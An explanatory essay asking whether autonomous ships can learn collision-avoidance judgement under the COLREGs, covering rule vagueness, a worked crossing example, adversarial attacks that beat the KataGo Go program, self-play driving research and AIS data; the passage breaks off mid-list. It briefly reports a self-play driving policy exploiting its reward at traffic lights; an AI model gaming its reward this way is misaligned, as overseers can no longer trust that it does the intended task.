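# Can autonomous ships learn safe situational judgement from data, and what validation would show it?

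## What judgement does a ship's officer exercise that a machine would have to learn?

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs) are the traffic rules for all vessels on the high seas and connected waters. They have been in force since 1977 under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. On a merchant ship, the officer in charge of navigation at the time, called the watchkeeper, applies these rules. The watchkeeper tracks surrounding traffic by eye and radar, works out which ships might come too close, and decides whether to turn, slow down or carry on.

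Since 2018 the IMO has been studying how its rules would apply to maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which can operate to some degree without human control. These ships will share the water with crewed ships for a long time, so each kind needs to behave in ways the other can understand. Engineers can program some of the COLREGs directly. Much of the rest depends on good seamanship (the standard of care of a competent mariner) and on situational judgement, which means choosing a safe action when the rules are open to interpretation, conflict, or do not cover the situation.

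### What the rules leave open

*U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026), published by the American ocean agency NOAA, reprints the current text. The rules that matter most for avoiding a collision, Rules 2, 5 to 8 and 13 to 19, contain only one numerical threshold, so the officer has to supply every other number. The threshold is in Rule 13, under which a ship is overtaking another if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees abaft the beam, that is, from well behind a line pointing straight out from the other ship's side.

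Rules 5 to 8 apply in any visibility. Rule 5 requires a proper look-out by sight, hearing and "all available means". Rule 6 requires a "safe speed", at which the ship can take effective action and stop in an appropriate distance. It lists factors to consider (visibility, traffic, stopping distance, wind and current, depth of water, the limits of the radar), but the list does not determine a speed. Under Rule 7, the officer must determine whether a risk of collision exists, and must assume it does if the compass bearing of an approaching ship "does not appreciably change" or if there is any doubt. Rule 8 calls for action that is taken in "ample time", is large enough for the other ship to notice, and results in passing at a "safe distance" without creating a new close encounter.

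Rules 13 to 18 apply to ships in sight of one another and mainly assign roles. An overtaking ship keeps clear. Two power-driven ships meeting on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses" both turn to starboard (right). When two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side keeps clear and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead. The ship that must keep clear is called the give-way vessel, and Rule 16 requires it to take "early and substantial action". The other ship, the stand-on vessel, must at first hold its course and speed under Rule 17. It may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not doing enough, and it must act once the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent the collision. Rule 18 ranks vessels by type, so an ordinary power-driven ship gives way to vessels that cannot manoeuvre or whose work restricts them, to vessels engaged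 in fishing, and to sailing vessels.

Rule 19 replaces this system when ships are not in sight of one another in or near fog, heavy rain or other conditions that restrict visibility. Rule 2 qualifies all the other rules. Under it, the crew are responsible for neglecting any precaution required by the "ordinary practice of seamen", but special circumstances may require them to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

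No rule defines that ordinary practice. Margat and Stadermann (2024), in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels*, treat it as a synonym of good seamanship and find no universally accepted definition of either. They quote one proposal from the legal literature, more useful to a court than to a programmer, that sets the standard at that of the average good master and crew and does not require extraordinary ability.

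Porathe (2019), in *Safety of autonomous shipping*, argues against adding exact distances and times to the COLREGs. In his view, a quantified text would have to be very long and would still miss cases, while open wording lets the rules keep up with changes in ships and training. He would make the algorithms precise instead.

Programmers have to set a numerical limit for what counts as a head-on encounter, and they do not all choose the same one. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a paper on monitoring an autonomous vessel's compliance, treats an encounter as head-on if the other vessel approaches within 10 degrees either side of the bow. *The Vagueness of COLREG versus Collision Avoidance Techniques* (Wróbel, Gil, Huang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 5-degree sector. If a ship approaches on a nearly opposite course from 7 degrees on the port (left) bow, the wider sector makes the encounter head-on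 and own ship must turn to starboard, while the narrower one makes it a crossing from port and own ship must hold its course. Under Rule 14(c), a human officer in doubt must assume the situation is head-on and act accordingly.

Words such as "safe" can be coded without a fixed cutoff. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a system built on fuzzy logic, in which a passing distance is "safe" to a degree between 0 and 1. Someone still has to decide what degree of safety to assign to each distance.

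Wróbel and colleagues also reviewed 79 collision-avoidance methods published up to the end of 2021 to see how much of the COLREGs they covered. None covered all the rules. Most dealt at least partly with Rules 7, 8 and 13 to 17, while a large share left out Rules 2, 6, 18 and 19. Almost all (99%) dealt with head-on meetings, but 82% did not address what "nearly reciprocal" means. These percentages are rough because the classification depends on the reviewers' own reading and the sample is now several years old. The pattern is still informative because the neglected rules include those on safe speed and on departing from the rules, where an officer relies most on experience.

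### A crossing at six miles

On a clear day, own ship steers north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Another power-driven ship, 6 nautical miles to the north-east (bearing 045 degrees), steers west at 10 knots.

The first thing to find is the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the ships will reach if neither changes course or speed. Measure everything from own ship, in miles east and miles north:

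- The other ship starts at (6 × sin 45°, 6 × cos 45°) = (4.243, 4.243).
- Its velocity is (−10, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so relative to own ship it moves at (−10, −12) knots. The square of that relative speed is 100 + 144 = 244.
- The time to CPA is (4.243 × 10 + 4.243 × 12) / 244 = 0.383 hours, or about 23 minutes.
- By then the other ship is 0.417 miles east and 0.348 miles south of own ship, and √(0.417² + 0.348²) = 0.54 miles.

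Own ship crosses the other's track after about 21 minutes, some 0.7 miles ahead of its bow.

A CPA of half a mile, roughly a kilometre, is a fragile margin. If the other ship were really making 12 knots instead of 10, the CPA would be zero. The compass bearing also moves only from 045 to 047 degrees in the first six minutes, which many officers would call no appreciable change. Under Rule 7, any doubt about whether there is a risk of collision means that the risk is deemed to exist.

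The other ship is on own ship's starboard side, so own ship must give way and should avoid crossing ahead if possible. It would usually turn to starboard and pass behind the other ship. The officer has to decide how far to turn and how soon. The table gives the resulting CPA in miles, assuming for simplicity that own ship turns instantly and the other ship holds its course and speed.

| Turn to starboard | At once (6.0 miles apart) | After 6 minutes (4.4 miles apart) | After 12 minutes (2.9 miles apart) |
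|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30° | 1.25 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 60° | 2.87 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| 90° | 4.24 | 3.04 | 1.84 |

A cautious 10-degree turn made at once is the worst choice in the table. Own ship would have crossed half a mile ahead, but the turn cancels that lead and leaves about 120 metres between the ships. A 30-degree turn is reasonable at the start, but after twelve minutes it is worse than doing nothing. What counts as "early" therefore depends on what counts as "substantial", and vice versa, and both depend on how much distance is enough, so an officer can't look them up separately.

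For that last number, at least, Porathe quotes a guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, which suggests a CPA of 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. In open water, then, a good officer would probably turn about 60 degrees within the first few minutes and keep watching until the other ship is past and clear.

In a narrow strait, own ship may have no room to turn. Rule 9 requires it to keep to the starboard side of the channel, with the bank or shallows beyond. Slowing down then becomes more attractive. On the same arithmetic, halving the speed at once would give a CPA of about 1.5 miles, with the other ship passing ahead, although a real ship loses speed gradually and would get less. The other ship must not cross the channel if that impedes a ship which can navigate safely only inside it, but own ship still has its own duties once a risk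 of collision exists. One dispute over how the narrow-channel and crossing rules fit together went to the English Court of Appeal. Porathe points out that in the traffic of the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, and off Skagen at the northern tip of Denmark, giving way to one ship can lead straight into a conflict with the next.

In fog, if the officer has detected the other ship by radar alone, Rule 19 applies, so there is no stand-on vessel and both ships must take avoiding action. Turning to starboard is still sensible, but the other ship, which the table assumed would hold its course, may well turn too. Twelve knots may also no longer be a safe speed. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) interprets the rules to mean that an infrared camera that picks out a ship in fog does not put the two ships "in sight" of one another. An autonomous ship would therefore have to estimate what human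 eyes could see to determine which rules the other ship's officer is following. Fog also comes in banks, so own ship may be in clear air while the other is hidden.

Or suppose the other vessel is a trawler with its nets out, one of twenty. Own ship must keep clear of it, even if it approaches from the port side. This holds only if the fishing gear restricts the vessel's ability to manoeuvre. Trolling lines do not count, so the officer has to recognise the kind of fishing from the lights or shapes the vessel displays. The 60-degree turn that worked in open water may point the bow at three more boats. The COLREGs give little help with this. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) emphasises that they are written for pairs of vessels and do not explicitly address encounters among more. Some of the boats may be too small for the radar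 to pick up in time, and not every vessel has to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcast of identity, position, course and speed. A good officer might slow down or go round the whole fleet long before any single CPA looks alarming.

### The parts of situational judgement

A ship's officer has to notice what is around the ship, interpret what it means and predict what it will do next. Psychologists call these three abilities together situation awareness. The officer also has to choose an action and know when to depart from a rule. These five parts of judgement overlap, since an officer often notices a ship because they expected it, but separating them helps show what existing equipment does.

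Detecting objects around a ship is already partly automatic. IMO performance standards require the radar on ships of 10,000 gross tonnage or more to acquire targets automatically and handle at least 40 of them; the requirements for smaller ships are lower. An older standard, IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995), requires tracking at least as reliable as a person plotting successive radar positions by hand. A machine would still have to detect what the radar misses. Margat and Stadermann describe why lights are hard for a camera to track at night. The ship's roll moves the light across the image, and the system must work out that two flashes a few seconds apart come from one buoy rather than two objects.

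Interpreting means deciding what kind of encounter this is and which rule governs it. Relative bearing and course are enough to separate most crossings from most overtakings, but they don't show whether a fishing boat is fishing or heading home. AIS broadcasts a vessel's status, but on crewed ships an officer sets it by hand and can get it wrong.

The fixed calculation may mislead most when it predicts other ships' movements, even though it looks strongest there. A plotting aid works out the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time to it for every tracked ship by extending present courses in straight lines. Porathe retells a 1972 collision in the English Channel that shows the weakness of this method. The pilot of the bulk carrier *Adarte* recognised a radar echo as the *St. Germain*, the ferry from Dunkirk to Dover, and assumed that it would cross ahead of him. He made a series of small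 turns to starboard to give way. The ferry's captain meant to turn to port and run down outside the traffic lanes before crossing. The *St. Germain* went on turning, the ships collided, and the ferry sank, killing several passengers. Local habits also affect how ships move. Porathe reports that the ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør tend to keep out of everyone's way, whatever the rules say about who should yield.

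To help the officer choose an action, larger ships have a trial manoeuvre function, which computes how a proposed turn or change of speed would affect the CPA of every tracked ship. It can produce a table like the one above in seconds. The officer still proposes the manoeuvre and decides how much distance is enough. An autopilot can then steer the new course, and on many ships it can follow a whole planned route.

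The officer, not any standard equipment, decides when to depart from a rule. If a third ship joins the earlier crossing from the port side, own ship becomes the give-way vessel towards one ship and the stand-on vessel towards the other. Rule 16 then requires it to turn, while Rule 17 requires it to hold its course. Wróbel and colleagues use a conflict of this kind to argue that the COLREGs work partly as guidance, which people supplement with common sense.

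A training exercise gives a rough idea of which parts of an officer's task require judgement. In *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road*, Dutta and Louis (2026) had students fill in a Captain's Report, the standard form in which a naval officer describes an encounter to a captain who is not on the bridge. Much of the form consists of measurements: range, bearing, bearing drift, and the distance and time of the closest point of approach. Students could work these out themselves or take relevant values from a simulated radar display. The form ends with the applicable rule and a recommended action, which students had to supply themselves.

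### Why learning, and what the terms mean

Norton Rose Fulbright argues that the best action is sometimes to break a rule, and that designers cannot list all such situations in advance, so the system will have to learn. Margat and Stadermann think programmed rules would be enough if good seamanship came down to a few well-rounded provisions. Since it does not, they think only a system that learns from data could accommodate it, possibly a hybrid with the well-known rules built in. These arguments against relying on programming alone are not evidence that learning will succeed, and Porathe doubts that the IMO would accept a system on the bridge that kept learning and did not behave in a precisely predetermined way.

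Such a system learns a policy, which is a function that turns what the system observes (positions, courses, speeds, the chart, the visibility) into an action, such as "come right to 060". The designer trains this function rather than writing it out. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the function until its outputs are good by some measure, and the two main approaches use different measures.

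Imitation learning judges a policy by how closely it agrees with people. The policy sees the start of a recorded encounter and proposes an action, and training adjusts the policy towards what the officer on that ship did. Porathe makes a similar proposal, to study AIS records from a given area to find out what mariners there treat as "early" and "substantial". One concern is that the records include officers who broke the rules or left little margin for error.

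In reinforcement learning the measure is a numerical reward, and the policy improves by trial and error. Because this could involve thousands of collisions, the trials take place in simulation, a computer model of ships, water and traffic. The designer of the reward still has to decide what the undefined words mean. Suppose the designer deducts points only when ships pass within one mile. In the encounter above, a 60-degree turn after twelve minutes then scores the same as the same turn made at once, so the policy doesn't learn to act early. The designer can add a penalty for lateness, but then has to decide what counts as late.

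Either way, the situations the policy meets in use may differ from those it was trained or tested on. This difference is called distribution shift. It would occur if a policy trained on pairs of cargo ships in open water were sent through the fishing fleet, or if a policy trained without fog had to navigate in it.

Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it is fit for the real task. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) contains a specification precise enough to verify, which requires the give-way vessel in a lasting encounter to manoeuvre within a set time and to have resolved the collision risk within twice that time. A computer can check this on any simulated voyage. But if the set time were twelve minutes, a ship in the encounter above could wait almost that long, turn 60 degrees, pass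 a little over a mile from the other ship and still meet the specification. Validation would have to establish whether a competent officer would accept that turn in that visibility and traffic, because the specification does not cover this.

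## Does mastery of chess and Go show that a machine could learn seamanship?

In *COLREGS* (2020), Harry Hirst, a master mariner and the managing partner of a law firm in Singapore, argues that the collision regulations need only minor amendments to accommodate autonomous ships. He thinks cameras and microphones could serve as a ship's eyes and ears under Rule 5 if the definitions allowed it. For the "ordinary practice of seamen" in Rule 2, he looks to artificial intelligence. He writes that computers can learn "(think: Chess; Go)", and that the technology to teach a ship's computer good seamanship may therefore already exist.

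Hirst makes the comparison with chess and Go briefly and hedges it, but the argument can be developed further. Nobody has defined good seamanship or a good Go move. Strong players recognise a good move, often without being able to say exactly why, and for decades programmers who tried to write that knowledge down as rules produced mediocre programs. The programs that overtook the professionals learned from experience. Hirst says officers learn seamanship in the classroom and from experience at sea. If experience can teach an officer what no rulebook spells out, and a computer can gain far more of it, the lack of a definition should not matter much. The computer wouldn't have to be perfect either, since Hirst attributes almost all collisions to human error, particularly failure to apply the rules properly.

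A poster on the mariners' forum gCaptain quotes this passage in a thread with the article's title, *COLREGS*, and calls the comparison "very questionable". The poster suspects that Rule 2 may be even harder for autonomous ships than the look-out rule, and expects that once developers fail to solve the problem as it stands, someone will try to change it. Whether the criticism of the comparison is fair depends on what the game programs had to work with and how much of that a ship would have.

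### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of each game but no examples of human play. It learned by self-play, with the same program playing both sides of every game.

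Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how this works in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way:

1. A neural network takes in the position on the board. It produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.
2. The program searches ahead from that position. It tries likely moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and uses the network to evaluate where each line of play leads. Then it plays a move that did well in the search.
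3. The program continues in this way, for both sides, until someone wins.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the preferences of the search, and its estimates of winning come closer to the actual result.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move captures a large group of stones and ends up selecting it 60% of the time. Training then raises the network's probability for that move towards 60% in similar positions. The next search starts from a better first guess, so it can find something better still. Over millions of games, the program can improve from random moves to play that no human can match.

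### What a ship would have to do without

The rules of Go define which moves are legal and who has won, but a program has to learn which moves are good. Most of the COLREGs describe good moves, but in vague words such as "early" and "substantial". The closest equivalent at sea to Go's rules on legal moves is the physics of the ship, which determines which manoeuvres are possible. A program can therefore try out manoeuvres without precise rules, but the vague wording makes them hard to score.

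The search in step 2 depends on knowing exactly what position follows each move. In Go this is easy, since a stone stays where the player puts it. A ship's program would need a model of how the hull responds to the rudder in wind and shallow water, and another of what the officers on nearby ships will do. Any error in those models would affect what the program learns.

Step 4 depends on an unambiguous result. A voyage that ends without a collision is a much weaker signal than a won game, because a near miss would also count as a success. If distance and timing are scored as well, the designer must again decide what counts as late and how heavily to penalise it. Researchers working on self-driving cars have the same difficulty, even though traffic law is more exact. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, point out that one standard driving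 test penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while another ignores red lights.

Go players also see the whole board, whereas a watchkeeper doesn't know what other officers intend and may miss a small boat entirely. This difference weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because programs have also done well at games with hidden information. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) mentions one that reached the level of human experts at Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, and Wang and colleagues mention one that beat professionals at poker. However, unlike a poker player, who knows every card that might turn up, an officer has no list of everything the ship might meet.

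AlphaZero's failures used computing time but did no harm. A ship's program can fail just as harmlessly in simulation, so the only question is how closely the simulated failures resemble real ones.

### Superhuman play and beginners' mistakes

Go meets all of these conditions, so self-play should work as well there as anywhere. Wang and colleagues tested this by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

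The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it. At first it faced early, weak versions of KataGo, and the researchers moved it up to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

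A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It left a few stones scattered in territory that KataGo had effectively won. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them, but under the scoring rules for computer Go they prevented KataGo from counting the territory. When KataGo passed too soon, the adversary also passed and won. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

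They repeated the attack against this defended version, and the result was more worrying. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo searching about 4,000 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

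The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and used the same trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

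KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. That stopped the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also tried two defences of their own. They trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds, and they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

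| Defence | Type of attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (KataGo, December 2023) | New trick that begins with KataGo giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
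| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks take more effort, and the separately trained attacker in the table almost stopped winning once the defender searched more deeply. But none of the defended programs became as hard to fool as a person. The rings that beat them differed in size and in the stones inside, which hardly matters to a human player. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took fairly little effort, but the protection did not carry over to close variants. They also mention another team's hybrid of the two network types, which resisted the ring positions better but still made mistakes in some of them.

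No one is likely to spend years of computing time training one ship to confuse another. These win rates also don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary games. Such failures must be rare, because enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before. This is troubling for ships, because it shows that a program can be far better than people on average and still fail in a situation that a beginner would handle, and that years of ordinary use may not reveal the failure. At sea, a fishing fleet or a confused officer can create a strange arrangement of ships without meaning any harm. No one knows how often such an arrangement would trigger a failure of this kind, though engineers can search for such weaknesses in simulation, much as Wang and colleagues did.

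### Which way to turn

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may be part of the cause, because a program that only plays opponents as strong as itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses game theory to explain another difficulty that self-play creates in traffic.

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If self-play in a two-player zero-sum game settles completely, it settles on an equilibrium. In such a game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will do at least as well as the equilibrium result, whatever the opponent does. KataGo shows that real training can stop well short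 of this ideal, but the theory at least supports self-play as a way to train for these games.

Avoiding a collision differs from chess and Go because the two sides share a goal and need to act compatibly. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, they pass safely if both turn to starboard or both turn to port. If one turns to starboard and the other to port, they turn towards the same patch of water.

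Now train a policy by self-play, with the same policy steering both ships. Let *p* be the probability that it turns to starboard, and assume it otherwise turns to port. The ships pass safely if both turn the same way, so the chance of a safe passage is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The slope of this expression is 4*p* − 2, which is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. A policy that starts at *p* = 0.6 therefore improves by turning to starboard more often, and one that starts at 0.4 improves by turning to port more often. The first ends at *p* = 1 and the second at *p* = 0, and both then pass safely every time in training with copies of themselves. But when a policy meets a human officer head-on who follows Rule 14 and always turns to starboard, the chance of a safe passage is *p*, so the second policy would fail every time.

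Lerer and Peysakhovich saw this happen in a small traffic simulation. Ten simulated drivers moved around a grid towards their goals, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another driver. The researchers repeated the training from scratch 20 times, and the drivers learned to keep left in some runs and right in others. When the researchers moved a driver into a group that kept to the other side, its score fell.

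The head-on case is easy to fix because Rule 14 states which way to turn, so the designer can reward turns to starboard. Habits that no rule states precisely are harder. A fleet of autonomous ships that met only its own members in training could learn that the give-way vessel turns at 2 miles and that the stand-on vessel holds its course until then. A human officer on a stand-on vessel might expect the turn by 4 miles. If the autonomous ship still hasn't turned at 3 miles, she may decide that it isn't going to act and manoeuvre herself, as Rule 17 allows. The autonomous ship then faces a stand-on vessel that changes course early, which it never met in training.

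Another of their experiments suggests that self-play may sometimes miss the human convention. Two simulated players could each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag at the same moment and earn 5 points each. A player who reached the stag alone got nothing. Ordinary self-play never discovered the joint hunt, because early in training the partner was too unreliable to make it worthwhile. A stand-on vessel faces a similar problem, since holding course is useful only if the other ship can be trusted to turn. A policy whose early partners steer at random might learn to avoid every ship instead.

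As a remedy, Lerer and Peysakhovich propose adding a little imitation. Their training maximises the usual reward plus a second term, the log-probability that the policy assigns to a few recorded actions of the group it will join. In the traffic simulation, 20 recorded actions were enough for the policy to learn to drive on the right side of the road, although they were far too few to teach driving by imitation alone.

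The method assumes that the group already has a stable convention, and Hirst gives reasons to doubt that one exists at sea. He has heard of officers who use the trial manoeuvre function to find the smallest turn that will clear the other ship by a few cables (a cable is a tenth of a nautical mile), which he considers bad practice. A policy that learned to fit in with those officers would also learn to do this.

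### Driving by self-play

The best evidence that self-play can work in traffic comes from cars. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy entirely by self-play, without recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, and one neural network controlled them all. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

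The researchers rewarded simulated drivers for reaching a goal and keeping to the lane, and penalised them for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Each driver had its own random weighting of these terms, so some were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No driver could observe another's weighting or destination, so the policy had to cope with behaviour it could not predict. This partly answers the worry about a program that only meets its equal.

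They then tested the policy on three standard driving benchmarks, none of which it had trained on, and it beat the best previous result on each. On one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. They reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. They attributed the rest to the behaviour of the simulated traffic or to scenarios that began with the car already in collision, typically with a pedestrian.

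This weakens several objections to Hirst's comparison. The policy worked without full information, handled dense traffic rather than a single opponent, and transferred to new maps and traffic. The result is weaker evidence about human conventions. In two of the three benchmarks, a formula sets how the surrounding cars speed up and brake, although the researchers describe tests among recorded human drivers. On the benchmark with 187 collisions, those cars follow the paths that real drivers took, but they don't react as people would. The tests on these two benchmarks last 8 to 14 seconds, while the crossing described earlier takes more than 20 minutes to reach its closest point.

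In another test the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But all the traffic in that test was copies of the same policy, with their weightings set for safety, and the policy that always turns to port would also do very well among copies of itself.

Much of the human convention probably came from the road, because the maps had lanes and drivers earned more reward for keeping to them. Some busy straits have traffic lanes on the chart, but a ship in open water has no marked lanes to follow.

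Later work on cars has had mixed results. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes policies trained for up to 100 billion simulated steps and tested both in self-play traffic and in traffic that followed a simple formula. More training alone did not close the gap in performance between the two kinds of traffic, although, according to the paper, Gigaflow's varied drivers overcame the problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas and eventually drive in Tartu, Estonia. Its policies negotiated intersections without collisions in purpose-built scenarios but fell short of Gigaflow on standard benchmarks. They ignored stop signs and found a way to exploit the reward at traffic lights. They also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, a fault that would be especially dangerous in a give-way vessel.

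Gigaflow largely left out perception, but *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned by self-play in simulation carries over to real-world observations after a light adaptation of the perception system. The problem of conventions has been harder to solve. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges for using self-play policies in the real world. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn of "effective but alien driving conventions". Their remedy, which is close to Lerer and Peysakhovich's, was to add 30 minutes of human driving to self-play to limit how far the policy could stray from human habits. The resulting policies coordinated with recorded human trajectories that they had not seen in training. The small amount of data is encouraging,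 but tests with live drivers would be more convincing, because a recording can't respond to what the policy does.

### Games without instructions

AlphaZero's programmers told it the rules, but in September 2026 a general-purpose AI model did well at games that come without instructions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize is a foundation that designs tests of how efficiently machines learn new things, and ARC-AGI-3 is its set of short turn-based games. People can solve all of the games, but a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

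GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, scored 62.7% when it played using ARC Prize's standard software, which carried forward only the notes it saved. With software that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves, its best score was 99.9%. In this second setup, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels compared. In one game, it recorded each object's position and the planned order of moves in shorthand.

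This result makes it hard to argue that a machine needs exact rules in advance, or millions of failures, before it can act competently in an unfamiliar setting. It also points to a way of learning seamanship that Hirst's examples didn't offer. A general model can read the COLREGs, textbooks, court judgments and accident reports before it steers a ship, and Astra's result suggests that such a model might also work out a situation that none of them describes.

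ARC Prize itself cautions that these games have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Nothing in the games changes until the player moves. A player can explore an unfamiliar game by trial and error and lose only a few actions, but a ship that steered at a trawler to see how it would respond would risk a collision. The games also contain no human officers who have to guess the player's intentions from a change of course, so a high score does not resolve the problem of conventions.

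Seamanship also still lacks a clear result. Gigaflow's designers wrote a reward for their drivers, and each ARC-AGI-3 game has a definite goal that a player either reaches or doesn't. For good seamanship, someone would have to write such a score or show the machine how competent officers behave. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic simulation, 800,000 rounds of self-play left the choice of which side of the road to use to chance, but 20 recorded actions settled it.

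## What can a machine learn from records of how ships have been navigated?

Large ships broadcast their movements by AIS, and shore stations have stored the broadcasts for years. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) released about 141 million AIS records from 2024, covering more than 30,000 vessels in eight busy parts of the Singapore Strait. If a policy could learn to steer from such records, nobody would have to define "early" or "safe", because the officers on those ships acted on their own sense of the words. But the records show very little about the reasons for a ship's movements.

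### What the recordings contain

AIS records include a ship's position, course, speed and heading, its stated status (such as "at anchor"), and its type, length and beam. A researcher can use these to calculate the range, bearing and closest point of approach (CPA) for any two ships that were broadcasting.

AIS does not record visibility, helm orders, what the officer could see, or vessels without a transmitter. Pham and colleagues warn that small craft are missing from their data, so their simulated collision rates may understate the real risk. AIS also does not record why an officer acted. If the give-way ship in the six-mile crossing turned 30 degrees to starboard after six minutes, the officer may have been giving way, making a planned turn, following an agreement made with the other ship by radio, or avoiding a yacht that had no AIS. The track looks the same in every case, so a policy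 trained on it may learn to associate the turn with the wrong cause.

Even the time of the turn is uncertain, because the Singapore records are about three minutes apart and Pham and colleagues fill the gaps with straight lines. In the six-mile crossing, waiting six minutes before a 60-degree turn reduced the CPA by almost a mile, so a three-minute uncertainty is serious for a policy that is supposed to learn what "early" means.

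Other recordings fill some of these gaps. Radar picks up many vessels that don't broadcast, but it doesn't identify them. Cameras can capture lights, shapes and fog, but not where the officer was looking. Many large ships also carry a voyage data recorder, which stores the radar picture, talk on the bridge, radio traffic and orders to the rudder and engine. This comes closest to recording why the crew made a manoeuvre, since a captain and an officer discussing it may explain their reasons aloud, though an officer alone on watch at night probably won't. AIS is still much easier to train on, because Danish and American bodies publish large archives of it, while voyage data recorders are designed for accident investigations and overwrite their old data.

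### From tracks to a policy

Perera (2019), in *Deep Learning towards Autonomous Ship Navigation and Possible COLREGs Failures*, proposes that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, could capture how a helmsman behaves and then navigate autonomous ships. Perera cites promising results in self-driving cars. The proposal also includes a decision support layer with a separate module for collision avoidance, so it does not rely on imitation alone.

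Researchers did not rush to take up imitation. Sarhadi, Naeem and Athanasopoulos (2022), in *A Survey of Recent Machine Learning Solutions for Ship Collision Avoidance*, found that reinforcement learning dominated machine learning work on planning a ship's movements. Pham and colleagues have now tried imitation on a large scale, and their work on Singapore's anchorages shows the steps involved:

1. They clean the tracks. They discard passages whose positions imply an impossible speed, keep those that last 5 to 60 minutes, and interpolate a position for every ten seconds.
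2. They cut the tracks into episodes. An episode begins when a cargo ship or tanker enters an area and ends when it anchors or leaves. Its final position becomes the goal.
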